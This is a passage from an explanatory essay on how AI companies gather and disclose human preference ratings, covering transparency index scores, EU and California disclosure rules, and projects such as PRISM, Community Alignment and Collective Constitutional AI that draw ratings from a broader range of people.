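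Readers can't tell from the record whether Indians and Americans chose differently, but they could if the company released each rater's country along with the individual choices. They also can't tell whether the five people who disagreed with the editors were careless or just liked other stories.

### What developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities score AI companies every year or so on 100 kinds of disclosure. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had seven criteria about data labour, including wages, legal protections and where workers lived. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all companies remained opaque.

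*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41. Part of that drop may come from a harder test, since 55 of the 100 criteria were new and others were stricter. But companies also cooperated less. According to a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent.

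Three of the new criteria concern data made by people. To meet them, a company must name its largest sources of such data, publish the instructions it gave them, and describe the workers' pay, protections and main countries. OpenAI scored zero on all three in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which assesses the model o3. The company had said only that some training data came from its users, human trainers and researchers.

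A company can earn a point without revealing much. IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall, earned its point for sources by stating that it had acquired no new human-generated data, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. A developer could truthfully say this and still train on an older public dataset of people's preferences. A company can also get the point for workers' conditions by stating that it doesn't know what they are. None of the three criteria covers how much time raters had, how often they agreed or how the company combined their choices.

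### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template sorts data by origin, such as public datasets, scraped websites, users and other AI models. It doesn't require a developer to say who its raters were, what they earned or what counted as a good answer.

Regulators can ask for more information than the public gets, so they could learn more about raters. Developers must keep technical documentation explaining how they obtained and selected their data, and the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice covers annotation methods and resources. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on transparency, but mostly for information about how people may use their models, such as usage policies.

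California's training-data law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and what types of labels it has. A company could probably satisfy the part about labels by writing that people marked which of two answers they preferred. Neither law requires developers to publish anything about those people.

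### Whether a public record is worth the cost

A detailed record can reveal who the raters are. In the imaginary pool of 60, there might be only one Indian screenwriter over 50, and colleagues who recognised her could look up every story she rejected. PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot replies from earlier sections, replaced names with codes, checked for personal information and forbade users to identify participants, but still warned that some risk remained. A company could publish totals and let only approved researchers see individual choices, but people with only the totals couldn't try another merging rule.

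Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some items than others. A style guide may reveal an unreleased product or years of work on a chatbot's manner, and job applicants could study it to pass the screening. A competitor would probably gain little from learning that two raters agreed 62 per cent of the time. A company could publish its rater agreement figures and exclusions immediately, and the style guide when it retires the model.

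Preparing the documents also takes time. Companies had four weeks, with a possible two-week extension, to write their reports for the 2025 index, and one company declined because its team was too busy. The effort is wasted if nobody reads the reports, and most chatbot users will never look up details such as the median time raters spent on each story.

Researchers would benefit from records of who the raters were. The study that linked Llama 2's wording to Nigerian English had to assume that Meta had used Scale AI's workers, and other researchers could only guess where the raters behind nine reward models lived. A list of countries and dates would have made both guesses unnecessary. For this purpose, a few lines about each preference dataset would be more useful than a long report on the whole model.

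### Asking a wider range of people

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own requests, and up to four of 21 chatbots answered the opening one. Participants then scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidance on what made an answer good. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, so participants' pay totalled only about £16,000.

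To see whether the choice of panel matters, Kirk and colleagues let small groups pick the chatbot that everybody would have to use. Panels of ten people were more likely than panels of 100 to pick one that the wider population scored poorly. Panels of 100 American men also tended to choose worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants chose at least as well as representative panels for the population on average, but worse for participants who weren't white, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

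Americans chose even the most popular chatbot only 45 per cent of the time they saw it, usually against three others. Rankings also differed by region. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans than overall. That could reflect a difference in taste, but it could also be chance, because the regional groups were much smaller than the full sample, and random samples of 100 people also ranked the leading chatbots very differently.

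For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, two expressing opposing values and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer from one of Meta's Llama models.

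The main analysis covers two contrasts from international research on values: tradition against secular reasoning, and physical and economic security against self-expression. The researchers scored each choice 0 for tradition or security, 0.5 for a balanced answer, and 1 for secular reasoning or self-expression, then averaged each person's scores on each scale. People in every country were spread across both scales. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side.

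Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers matched 41 per cent of human preferences. This is the share of people whose scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales, not the share who liked the answers. Some of the spread among people may be noise, since somebody who clicked at random on seven prepared answers would typically land about 0.15 from the middle of the scale. But noise wouldn't explain why the models leaned so consistently one way.

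In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked people to write rules for a chatbot instead of judging its answers. Around 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it, a method it called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias in a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable.

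In 2025, OpenAI compared the opinions of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, found that the two mostly agreed, and changed the document in some places where they didn't. It released a dataset from this work, CoVal, in which participants ranked four answers twice, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. They also marked any answer they found unacceptable and explained their rankings.

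This is a sensible way to separate a personal preference from a judgment about what suits everyone, although the two may coincide. For a question about whether people should stop eating beef, eight of the 14 participants gave the same ranking both times.

The projects differ in how far they looked at style and in whether they affected a model that people use.

| Project | Questions about style | Effect on a deployed model |
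|---|---|---|
| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | Some. Participants rated how well-written and creative replies were, but wrote most of their requests about values or controversies. | None reported. The team compared existing chatbots. |
| Five-country survey, by Zhang and colleagues | None. The prepared answers differed in values. | None reported. The team trained test copies of Llama. |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Very little. People proposed general rules, a few of them about tone or balance. | A small one. Anthropic added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. |
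| OpenAI's public-input work and CoVal | No separate questions, though some participants' explanations mention tone. | Unclear. OpenAI changed its Model Spec, which doesn't establish that a released model behaved differently. |

None of these projects were designed to study taste in fiction or poetry, although a PRISM participant could ask for a story. Kirk and colleagues also told the chatbots to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the scores. That limit would rule out almost every story, though not the two rain poems. Length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores. But the limit had removed much of the difference in style, so this result can't show that style matters little to people.

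In PRISM's opening survey, nearly everyone considered it important for a chatbot to be factual and fluent, but opinions varied widely on whether creativity mattered.

### Giving the panel a real choice

A diverse panel of raters can't show its range of taste if all the answers are alike. Suppose a model writes an unrhymed rain poem 5 per cent of the time, and raters see four separate drafts. In about 81 per cent of the sets, all four poems rhyme (0.95⁴). A rater who dislikes rhyme can then only pick the rhyming poem they dislike least. Recruiting 15,000 people instead of 100 wouldn't change the 81 per cent figure.

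Zhang and colleagues studied this problem using values. They took the opening requests from PRISM and had GPT-4o act as a rater with a preference fixed in advance, choosing whichever answer best expressed a particular value, such as respect for tradition. They then trained two Llama models on these choices and measured how often the trained versions expressed that value more strongly than the originals.

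When the answers came from separate requests to one model, the trained versions won only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. PRISM's original answers gave much the same result, even though they came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single Llama model to write four answers together, representing "diverse values". Models trained on these sets won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

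As with verbalized sampling, asking for several answers at once produced kinds of answer that the model seldom gave by default. On the everyday requests from the survey, sets of four separate answers included a traditional one 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking for variety raised this to 60 per cent. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the win rates depend on what it classes as traditional. But it did both for every set, so the comparison between sets is fairly convincing.

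The same approach should work for style, although none of these projects tried it. A developer could ask for four rain poems that differ in rhyme, tone and how much they leave unsaid, and show them to the panel. The imaginary record above would therefore need another line on how the company produced the stories. Without it, 62 per cent agreement might mean that raters have different tastes, or that the stories were too similar for anyone to have a clear preference.

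Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to collect a much larger dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their education and country. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinions divide on the same material. Participants explained 44 per cent of their choices. Although the project was designed to study values, researchers could learn about style with little effort by searching those explanations for remarks about tone or wording.

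A model asked to make its answers different may exaggerate the differences. In the CoVal question about beef, one answer listed considerations on both sides, one defended free choice, one defended culinary tradition and one said people must stop eating beef. Nine of the 14 participants found the last one unacceptable. Several objected to being told what to do, and one called it preachy. A gentle argument for giving up beef might have done better, but participants weren't shown one. Similarly, if the only unrhymed poem in a set of four were also the gloomiest, it could be hard to tell whether raters were reacting to its form or its mood.

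### Finding people whose tastes differ

Most of these projects balanced their panels by characteristics such as age, gender and region. This is worthwhile when those groups disagree, but demographics often predict an individual's judgment poorly, so a panel that matches the census may still not reflect the population's mix of tastes.

Suppose that 20 per cent of a population reads poetry, and that 70 per cent of these readers prefer the unrhymed rain poem, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Overall, 30 per cent prefer it. Now suppose a recruiter fills every quota for age, gender and country, but the job attracts few poetry readers, so they make up only 5 per cent of the panel. The unrhymed poem's share falls to 22.5 per cent, and the gap between the poems' scores grows from 0.85 to 1.24. A table of the raters' demographics would not reveal this error.

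Asking applicants what they read would help, but people may exaggerate. A better test would have them compare ten pairs of very different poems or stories, then repeat a few pairs later to see which preferences last. The company would also need to give the test to a representative sample of the public to learn how common each taste is. It could then recruit raters in those proportions, or include extra people with a rare taste and give each of their choices less weight.

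A developer has to decide whose taste the rater panel should represent, and the general public's isn't always the right choice. People who ask a chatbot for poems may have different tastes from the public, and a poetry magazine's readers certainly will. The model will learn a rare taste only if the rule for combining ratings preserves it.

### When everyone follows the same guide

Ratings from a panel with the right mix of tastes may reflect little of that mix if every member works from the same style guide. Suppose 70 per cent of one panel and 30 per cent of another prefer rhymed poems. Both panels receive a guide that favours unrhymed poems, and 80 per cent of raters on each panel follow it while the rest go by their own taste. The rhymed poem wins 14 per cent of the choices on the first panel and 6 per cent on the second, so a difference in taste of 40 percentage points shrinks to 8 points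 in the data.

PRISM gave its raters no guidance on what makes an answer good. A company that sells a chatbot may reasonably want its raters to follow a guide, especially about tone, but, as Coyne argues, it shouldn't present the raters' choices as the public's.

A developer could measure the rating guide's influence by giving it to a random half of a varied panel and asking the other half only which poem they would rather read. Both halves would see the same pairs of poems. If they chose alike, the guide would be having little effect. If raters with the guide agreed with one another far more often than those without it, the developer would know that much of the agreement in its data came from its instructions.
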